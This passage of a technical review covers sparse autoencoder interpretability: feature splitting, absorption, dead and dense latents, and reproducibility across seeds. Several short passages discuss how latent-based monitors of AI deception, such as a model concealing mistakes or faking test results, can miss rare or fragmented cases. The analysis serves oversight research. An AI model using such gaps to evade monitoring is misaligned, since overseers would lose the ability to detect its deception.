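A dictionary with 768 latents has only one for each dimension of GPT-2's activations, so it is expected to be incomplete. The more useful test used two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Adding latents from the wider SAE again tended to reduce the narrower one's error when they had no close counterpart there, although the similarity cut-off for a close counterpart was 0.4 instead of 0.7. In the GPT-2 series, the gains continued up to the widest SAE, which had 98,304 latents, and the last doubling still lowered the error by 6%. Some of that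 gain may come from splitting existing latents into finer ones, but a user who finds no latent for a concept in a Gemma Scope dictionary shouldn't conclude that Gemma doesn't represent it.

### What a large dictionary combines

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if they combined them. Leask and colleagues explain why with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and it needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined latents even though colour and shape are independent, whereas absorption in its simplest form requires one concept to imply the other. The two L latents may have the same explanation. With 26 latents for letters and two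 for case, every word would need two active latents, but with 52 combined latents it would need only one.

To see whether real latents are combinations, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Another latent, for the Android operating system, split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

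To check these decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's parts, or meta-latents, and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. The meta-latents of a large SAE therefore look much like the latents of a small SAE.

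That is good evidence that latents in a wide dictionary aren't atomic, but weaker evidence that the model itself builds Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. A model that stores each concept as a unit could also give related concepts overlapping directions. The multiple-choice test doesn't help much here, because the wrong answers were random latents and a vague description would often have been enough. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they tested only two language models and no SAEs with millions of latents.

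### When L0 is too low

Sparsity can also distort a latent's direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that an SAE with too few active latents mixes features that tend to occur together, because mixing them improves the reconstruction.

Their worked example has two features, A and B, at right angles and of equal strength. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE may use only one latent at a time. If the active latent points exactly along A, it reconstructs A perfectly but misses B whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. Suppose it points along $0.6A + 0.4B$ instead. It now makes a small error in both cases, and the average is

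$$0.4 \cdot \frac{0.4^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{(0.6-0.4)^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2} \approx 0.154.$$

The wrong direction has less than half the error of the right one. The example is a little awkward because B never occurs without A, so an SAE that could change both latents would eliminate the error through absorption, using one latent for A alone and one for the pair. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version that doesn't need a hierarchy. Whenever the limit forces a TopK SAE to leave out a feature that is present, some small step from the correct dictionary towards mixing lowers the error.

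Their experiments with artificial data gave consistent results. In one, an average of two out of five features were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution. Latents for features that often occurred with a common feature took on some of that feature's direction. When the features tended not to occur together, the latents took on a negative amount of that direction. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a little of the opposite of Harry Potter, which probably doesn't correspond to any concept.

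A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary with all the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A developer choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 also made some latents wrong, but many stayed correct, while an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

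Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly. Mixing concepts within latents makes decoder directions more alike, so they measured the average similarity between pairs of directions. They also ran k-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated the correct L0 at about 200 to 250. Most open SAEs with a known L0 on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, and the range Google recommends for Gemma Scope 2 is also below 100.

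This seems to clash with the first-letter task, where Gemma Scope latents did best at a much lower L0. But that task scored a single latent, while the probes at layer 12 could combine 16, and a probe that can combine latents has more signals to use when more of them are active. An L0 of 200 may well be better for a classifier and worse for a person who reads one latent at a time. The similarity measure doesn't settle which L0 is best, because in some layers it stays almost flat over a wide range of values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The evidence that a low L0 causes mixing is strong, but the evidence for the figure of 200 to 250 is much weaker.

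### When granularity is a choice, and when it isn't

Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split of L a problem in itself. Both latents are easy to identify, and some users will prefer the pair to a single latent. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a coarse dictionary for an overview and a finer one for details. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths, because the best width for a single-latent probe varied between their eight datasets. Gemma Scope allows this at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs in seven widths, from 16,384 latents to about a million, but most other layers have only two widths.

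This is a fair defence for someone who is exploring a model and can look at all the related latents, but it fails when someone wants to count features. Lieberum and colleagues say that Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes two SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on the same activations with different objectives. The ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the area around one direction, while the SAE trained to preserve the model's later computation used two. At positions after the first token, interfering with that direction barely changed the model's output.

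Some of the overlap is hard to spot from labels. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe "feature sharding", in which latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the" and latent 46571 on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample, and only seven times together, yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the activations where neither latent was active raised the model's score for the word "aim" by about the same amount (0.56 and 0.61), and the two directions' overall effects were almost parallel. Judged by their effect on the model's output, the two latents are closer to one concept than two.

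The count doesn't have to grow. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. As the researchers allowed more components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. It grew for transcoders, a relative of SAEs that imitates a layer's computation. A count that rises with the number the developer allows can't be a fact about the model. Staying stable doesn't prove, though, that the components are the model's own units.

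Splitting also matters when someone wants to switch a concept off. If four latents fire together and contribute equally to a concept's direction, ablating one removes only a quarter of it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests this is one reason fewer latents passed its tests in Llama 3.1 8B, since it scored each latent separately. If the latents fire in different contexts instead, like the two for L, ablating one removes the concept completely in some contexts and leaves it untouched in others. A researcher who tests only the first kind of context will think the edit worked. Mixing causes the opposite error, because ablating or turning up a latent that contains several correlated features affects all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains many of the disappointing results with steering.

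The risk is greatest for someone who monitors a behaviour through a single latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. A monitor on the comma latent would detect commas perfectly but miss every question mark. Such gaps are harder to identify for deception than for punctuation, because nobody has a complete list of the forms deception can take. A deception monitor may therefore detect white lies but miss faked test results.

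Monitoring the whole group helps if the user can find every latent in it, but the false alarms add up. If each of ten latents fires wrongly on 0.1% of tokens, the group may fire wrongly on as many as 1%. Developers could also try to prevent splitting during training. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise latents with similar directions for being active together across a batch of text, and report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. Users of an existing dictionary would have to wait for its developer to retrain it.

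## What are the latents that never fire, or fire almost everywhere?

A dictionary's width also overstates its coverage when some of its latents are dead, meaning they never fire. Dense latents fire on more than 10% of all tokens, far too often for a concept like deception or French poetry. Both kinds are hard to label, because there are no examples of a dead latent firing and so many of a dense one that they may have nothing obvious in common.

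### How latents die

Training adjusts an SAE's weights in many small steps, and a token changes a latent's encoder weights only if the latent fires on that token. If a latent fires on no tokens, its encoder weights never change, so it never starts firing.

Some latents are silent from the start. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain this by splitting a latent's score (the number that the encoder computes before it sets anything to zero) into two parts:

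$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $w$ is the latent's encoder direction, $x$ is the list of activations for one token, and $\mu$ is the average of those lists over all tokens. The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate starts 10 below zero on every token, and the other coordinates almost never add enough to bring it above zero. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts 10 above zero and fires on almost every token.

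How many latents this affects depends on $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, the size of the average relative to the size of the variation around it. With random starting weights, the share of latents whose score stays negative on all test tokens is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. The share is about one in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$ and 20% at $\gamma = 5$, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK SAEs can do much worse, because a latent must also rank among the $k$ highest scores at least once. When the constant part dominates, the same $k$ latents rank highest on every token. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, up to 99.2% of the dictionary would be dead.

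Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with a correlation of 0.82 for negative scores and 0.89 for the TopK cutoff. The worst cases were mostly biology models. Settings that left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 left 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues trained an SAE without dead latents on every language model they tried, so a constant offset is probably not the main cause of dead latents in language-model SAEs.

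Latents can also die when activations vary along only a few directions, because a latent that points elsewhere never scores highly enough to fire. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) connects this to dead latents in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs trained on the output of the model's attention layers, which copy information between tokens, had far more dead latents than those trained on the residual stream.

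Making an SAE wider may add few live latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 77.4% of latents were dead in an ordinary SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. In an SAE three times as wide, 89.4% were dead, so some 33,000 extra latents added only about 1,500 live ones. An SAE of the original width that scored latents by cosine similarity had 28.2% dead. These SAEs were trained on 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Alibaba used for Qwen-Scope, so the percentages are weak evidence about Alibaba's release.

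### How developers revive them

One remedy, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Another, the auxiliary loss, gives dead latents corrections even though they don't fire. The method takes the dead latents with the highest scores, uses only them to compute a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the SAE's error $e = x - \hat{x}$, and adds

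$$\alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

to the training loss. *Qwen-Scope* sets $\alpha$ to 1/32. The corrections turn dead latents towards whatever the live ones leave out, until some of them start to fire on their own.

The auxiliary loss can greatly reduce the number of dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a paper on medical search, describes SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on a Gemini model's text embeddings. With $k = 64$, an average of 2,713 latents were dead without the auxiliary loss and 38 with it. Raising $k$ to 256 also helped, leaving 374 dead without the auxiliary loss.

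Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the auxiliary loss and initialized each latent's encoder in the same direction as its decoder. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss helps latents that narrowly miss the TopK cutoff, but does little for latents that a large constant offset holds below zero. Those latents recover only as training slowly moves the SAE's bias toward the average activation. Subtracting the average before training avoids this delay. On a protein model called ESM3, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to almost none.

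A dictionary with few dead latents isn't necessarily a good one either. Zhang and Wang warn that a loss penalizing dead latents may encourage feature sharding, which divides one direction among several latents. When this happens, the developer reports fewer dead latents, but the dictionary covers no more concepts.

### What developers report and what outsiders count

About 65% of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, compared with 7% of the 16 million in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4. Both companies called a latent dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. The language models differed, but Gao and colleagues' 90% figure suggests that the training method explains much of the gap.

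Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't mean Claude has only 12 million concepts. A dictionary with more latents than the model has concepts could have dead latents because they are surplus, as Zhang and Wang point out. *SynthSAEBench*, however, assumes that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features. If so, dead latents are a failure of training, and the missing concepts are still in the model.

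Independent counts of dead latents in the best-known public dictionaries are hard to find. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* plots the share of dead latents by layer for Llama Scope, but no comparable outside count seems to exist for Gemma Scope, Goodfire's SAEs (which Goodfire trimmed before release) or Qwen-Scope. Alibaba's team says that almost all its SAEs ended training with "a negligible number of dead features", but gives no percentage or definition in that passage.

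Zhang and Wang made the broadest outside count, examining 610 SAEs, including some they had trained themselves. Their results depend almost entirely on the definition of "dead".

| Dictionaries | Counted by | Definition of "dead" | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 34 million latents | Anthropic | No firing in 10 million tokens | About 65% |
| OpenAI, 16 million latents | OpenAI | No firing in 10 million tokens | 7% |
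| SAEBench, Gemma 2 2B | Zhang and Wang | Fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens | 29% on average |
| SAEBench, Pythia-160M | Zhang and Wang | Fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens | 39% on average |
| Can Rager's SAEs, Gemma 2 2B | Zhang and Wang | Fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens | 50% on average |
| All 610 SAEs | Zhang and Wang | No firing in about 122,000 tokens | Near zero for every design |

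The threshold of 1 in 1,000 is too strict for a wide dictionary. In an SAE with $M$ latents, the average latent fires on L0/$M$ of tokens. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, that is 0.6 in 1,000, so the average latent would count as dead even in an SAE that works as intended. This probably explains why BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with a median L0 of about 50, had the highest death rates in the survey, while Gated SAEs, with a median L0 of 1,383, had almost none.

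A latent that rarely fires can also be one of the best in its dictionary. In an SAE for a radiology model, a latent labelled as a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm) fired on only 159 of 500,000 inputs, so the 1-in-1,000 rule would count it as dead. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that the label predicted the latent's firing with an F1 of 0.97.

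Dead latents can also distort other measurements. When Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents with nearly the same decoder direction, just over half the pairs in JumpReLU SAEs included a latent that never fired on a sample of 12,000 tokens. They suggest that these latents have barely moved from their random starting directions and match by chance. This is doubtful, because two random directions in several hundred dimensions almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, the threshold Zhang and Wang used. Either training pushed many of these latents together, or many of them do fire, but too rarely to show up in the sample.

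### A silent latent may only be rare

No finite sample can prove that a latent is dead. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no firing in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a latent doesn't fire on any of a million tokens, we can be 95% confident only that it fires on fewer than about 3 tokens in a million. Even with the 10 million tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic used, a latent that didn't fire could still have a rate of up to about 3 in 10 million.

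The real uncertainty is larger because tokens aren't independent. A latent for sailing may fire 50 times in one article about a regatta and never in the next thousand articles. If the million tokens come from 1,000 documents, it is safer to count documents. We can then conclude only that the latent fires in fewer than about 3 documents in 1,000, by the same calculation.

This matters for detecting dangerous behaviour. A latent might fire when a model conceals a mistake from its user, on average once in 10 million tokens. It would have a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of a million tokens and a 37% chance in a sample of 10 million, but it would fire about 100 times a day in a service that generates a billion tokens a day. A developer who deletes latents that didn't fire in a sample might remove this one before release, and outsiders would never know it had existed.

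Whether a latent looks dead depends as much on the kind of text it is tested on as on the amount. A latent for Chinese looks dead on a purely English sample, and one for concealed mistakes may look dead on any number of encyclopedia articles, because no assistant is making mistakes in them. Before calling such a latent dead, a tester would need text in which the behaviour occurs, such as transcripts of a model trained or prompted to behave badly.

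The dictionary may also have no latent for the behaviour. A concept that appears on one token in 10 million would have come up about 50 times in Qwen-Scope's 0.5 billion training tokens, probably too few for a latent to learn it. An SAE with no dead latents could still miss the concept, so a low death rate is no evidence that a dictionary covers rare dangers.

Rarity also makes a label hard to check. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random test sample will probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score despite omitting Los Angeles, because the correct prediction for every token is that the latent doesn't fire. Latents that fire on nearly everything have the same problem, because a random sample contains no tokens on which they don't fire.

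### Where dense latents come from

The constant offset that keeps some latents from ever firing can also make others fire on every token. For years it was unclear whether dense latents in language-model SAEs were a side effect of this kind or reflected something the model represents on most tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second view.

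For their main test, they trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found its dense latents. They removed every direction that those latents spanned from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, whereas it should have learned a fresh set if they were a by-product of training. As a control, the team removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, and dense latents appeared as usual. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

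Longer training didn't remove dense latents either. Their number settled within about 100,000 steps and then stayed the same.

Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. For each latent $i$, Sun and colleagues calculated

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. If another latent points the opposite way in both, the two cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

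The likely reason is that a latent can't have a negative value. If the model uses both directions along a line, for instance one for "early in the sentence" and the other for "late", an SAE needs a latent for each direction. Two dense latents with separate labels may therefore represent two halves of one quantity.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's 16,384-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using an automatic test for each class.

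| Class | What the latents track | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Layer 5, latent 4341: starts of sentences |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text, which changes from text to text | Layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Layer 25, latents 13748 and 14325: how uncertain the model is |
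| Alphabet | The first letter of possible next tokens | Layer 25, latent 15287: the letter R |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Layer 2, latent 15089 |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most | A pair of opposite latents with a cosine similarity above 0.75 to that direction |

Position latents are the easiest to accept as real, since a model needs to track how far into a sentence each token is. One of them, latent 8680 in layer 5, fires at the start of paragraphs. It did not fire on line breaks that the researchers had inserted for formatting, so it seems to respond to actual paragraphs rather than a punctuation mark.

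Alphabet latents show how a label can describe the wrong thing. Latent 15287 fires on 16% of all tokens, whatever letter they start with, but 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Unlike the first-letter latents in the absorption tests, it concerns the next token, so someone who labelled it from the texts on which it fires would probably miss its connection to R.

The evidence for meaningful-word latents is weaker. In early layers, whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts when many dense latents fire with an AUC of about 0.8, which leaves much of their firing unexplained. The PCA pair has no obvious meaning, and changing the SAE's width or L0 didn't remove it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some other models, dozens of latents share the dominant direction that this pair represents.

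The best evidence that the model uses a dense latent comes from the nullspace class. A language model's last step multiplies the activations by a matrix that gives each possible next token a score. Activity in some directions has almost no direct effect on these scores. But just before this step, the model divides all the activations by their overall size, so extra activity in one of those directions shrinks everything else. This brings the scores closer together and raises the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

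Latents 13748 and 14325 form an opposite pair whose activity closely follows the model's entropy. When the team removed the pair's direction, entropy fell. The drop was much smaller when they also kept the model from adjusting its overall scale, as expected if the pair affects entropy through that scale. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

Dense latents are a small part of an SAE's dictionary but a large share of the latents active on a typical token. The 21 dense alphabet latents in layer 25 are 20% of that layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Since each fires on more than 10% of tokens, at least ten are active on an average token. In an SAE with an L0 of 60, ten latents would be a sixth of those active.

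### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents cause the most trouble for anyone who relies on labels, because they fire on different subjects in different texts. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another, they fired on healthcare and a press conference, respectively. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair works like a register, storing which of the text's main ideas is currently active.

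They tested this by steering. Gemma continued a text three times, once normally, once with the first latent of a pair turned up, and once with the second turned up. Another language model then judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages where the first latent had fired or to those where the second had. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in this judgement went in the intended direction, compared with about half expected if steering only added noise.

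When the judge compared the continuations with passages from other texts, its verdict was usually unclear. For latents 7541 and 2009, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 4% to 71%. That comparison is less convincing than the steering result, because a continuation resembles the text it continues. Sun and colleagues also admit that the latents could represent a general property that is the same everywhere but hard for people to name.

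No fixed label works for a latent like 7541. When a language model was given five examples from a single text, it described the latent as being about the band Greta Van Fleet, childhood trauma, or totalitarian politics, depending on the text. When the examples came from different texts, it gave vague descriptions such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". If such a latent's strongest examples came from a few articles on fraud, it could be labeled "fraud", and a monitor that relied on the label would flag text containing ordinary facts about casinos.

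### Artifact or signal?

The removal test is strong evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. An SAE has to reconstruct any direction that varies a lot on most tokens, whether or not later layers use it. The entropy and steering experiments directly test whether the model uses what the latents reflect, but they cover only a few latents. The removal test covered one layer of one model, and that layer has unusually many dense latents.

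Some dense latents may still be artifacts. Sun and colleagues found very dense latents whose directions match the SAE's bias, the constant list of numbers that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. These latents may serve the same function as the bias, which would fit the constant offset that Simon and colleagues describe. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of several sparse features.

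Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they examined, and that share depends on the cutoffs they chose. For example, they classed a latent as a meaningful-word latent only if its AUC was above 0.75.

Rajamanoharan, a co-author who also worked on Gemma Scope, had some stake in the conclusion that its dense latents aren't bugs. But he had also co-written a proposal to remove dense latents by adding a penalty during training, which the new paper argues against. If the signal is real, a penalty won't remove it from the model. The SAE would have to leave it out of the reconstruction or spread it over many rarer latents, which might then look more specific than they are.

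If a dense latent is an artifact, its label is meaningless and users should ignore it. If it reflects a real signal, the label has to describe a quantity or a role, such as "position in the sentence" or "uncertainty about the next word", and how strongly the latent fires matters more than whether it fires. Even then, a single latent may not correspond to a single signal, because dense latents are active together so often that an SAE can reconstruct the activations just as well from mixtures of the true directions. Sun and colleagues think this may be why they had trouble separating latents that track sentences from those that track paragraphs.

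A dense latent's firing cannot reveal something rare. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" fires on 30% of tokens, but deception is present on only 0.1% of them. Even if the latent never misses a case, at most one in 300 of its firings is correct. A high activation threshold might isolate the true cases, but then the developer should report precision and recall at that threshold. Developers could easily publish each latent's firing rate, which would let readers quickly rule out many labels of this kind.

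## Would a second training run find the same latents?

A second training run often finds different latents. A latent can fire at a sensible rate and have an accurate label, yet be in the dictionary only because of the random seed that set the SAE's starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, differing only in the seed. In the largest test, on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in a dictionary of about 131,000 had a close counterpart in the second dictionary.

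### How to match two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order. Swapping latents 3 and 500 in both the encoder and the decoder doesn't change the reconstruction. Latent 500 in one SAE therefore has no particular connection to latent 500 in another, so researchers have to work out which latents correspond before comparing them.

Taking each latent's nearest neighbour is the simplest way, but several latents can then end up with the same counterpart. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average similarity:

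$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the first SAE, $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the second, and $M$ is the width. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to latents X and Y, while latent B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing A with its nearest neighbour X leaves B with Y, for a total similarity of 1.0. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6.

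Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

A similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two "shared" latents can differ noticeably. The exact cutoff matters less because the similarities fell into two clusters, one high and one low. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same share of latents counted as shared.

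The rule uses both encoder and decoder directions because a decoder direction doesn't show when a latent fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have decoder directions at right angles, even when the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for possessives have decoder directions similar enough to pass a test that ignored the encoder.

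### What two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose's main test used SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens, for one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. A blog post on the same question from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reports about 53%, so the overlap probably depends on details of the set-up.

The team then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in all. In an average run, about 35% of the latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in any other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every run, while others are almost unique to one. The share found in only one run fell slowly as the team added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

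Two training runs can find different latents because an SAE's loss has many local optima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve. The starting weights determine which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed, so a developer who retrained on new text might see even less overlap.

Many of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe every latent in two of the SAEs, then tested whether each description could separate texts on which the latent fired from texts on which it didn't. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also did well. Latent 12314 in the first SAE fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, against an average of 0.72. The algorithm paired it, at a similarity of 0.10, with latent 6024 in the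 second SAE, which fires on short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Latent 12314 still fires on court citations, so its label still fits and someone who wants to find court citations can use it. But its absence from the other run makes it hard to argue that the latent is one of the model's own units. Differences between seeds also weaken any conclusion from a failed search, because a developer who looks for a deception latent and finds none might have found one with another seed.

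### Why older SAEs looked more reproducible

Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier studies that found much more overlap, with over 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2. One is by Leask and colleagues. The other, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), plotted each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in a second run.

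Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the older SAEs having fewer latents and using ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

In Paulo and Belrose's tests on Pythia, wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same trend for its Gemini SAEs, where two seeds matched 91.8% of 512 latents, 87.0% of 4,096 and 54.5% of 32,768. The largest SAE also had 64 active latents instead of 32, so width may not explain the whole drop. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a 15-latent SAE for sorting sentences of a model's reasoning into types. Five retrained copies matched at an average rate of 93.3%.

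But width can't be the main reason in Braun and colleagues' case, because their SAEs were not much smaller than the Pythia SAEs. Theirs had 46,080 latents, about 26,000 of which were alive in the SAE they compared. The L1 penalty is a better explanation. When Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

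One likely reason is that L1 penalizes some equivalent solutions more than others. Suppose the SAE has to produce a direction of length 1. One latent pointing exactly that way needs an activation of 1. Two latents pointing 45 degrees to either side need activations of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, so the L1 penalty favours the single latent. TopK doesn't penalize strong activations, so both solutions are equally good as long as two places among the top $k$ are free, and which one the SAE learns can depend on the seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes this argument for the one direction along which activations vary most.

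This would also explain why raising $k$ reduced the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests, since a larger $k$ leaves more places free. Absorption can't explain that result, because it gets worse when $k$ is small. Longer training increased the overlap, which was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

Braun and colleagues found another case in which a looser objective produced less consistent latents. They trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's final predictions, not to reconstruct activations. SAEs trained this way from two different seeds learned quite different latents. When they also required the SAEs to preserve the activations in later layers, the latents became similar again.

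Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the most detailed comparison of designs. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent reappears:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

A match here needs only a decoder similarity of 0.7. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They then repeated the measurement for other designs.

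| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Developers moved from L1 to newer designs because these reconstruct activations better with the same number of active latents. In the table, the L1 design needs 91 active latents to explain about as much variance as TopK does with 32, but it has far more stable latents. JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope, falls between the two.

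Reproducible latents aren't necessarily correct, though. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights are, so an L1 SAE could learn the same S latent with the same gaps in every run.

### The seed behind Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose privately that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. In the initialisation section of their Gemma Scope report, Lieberum and colleagues describe how they set the starting weights but don't mention the seed.

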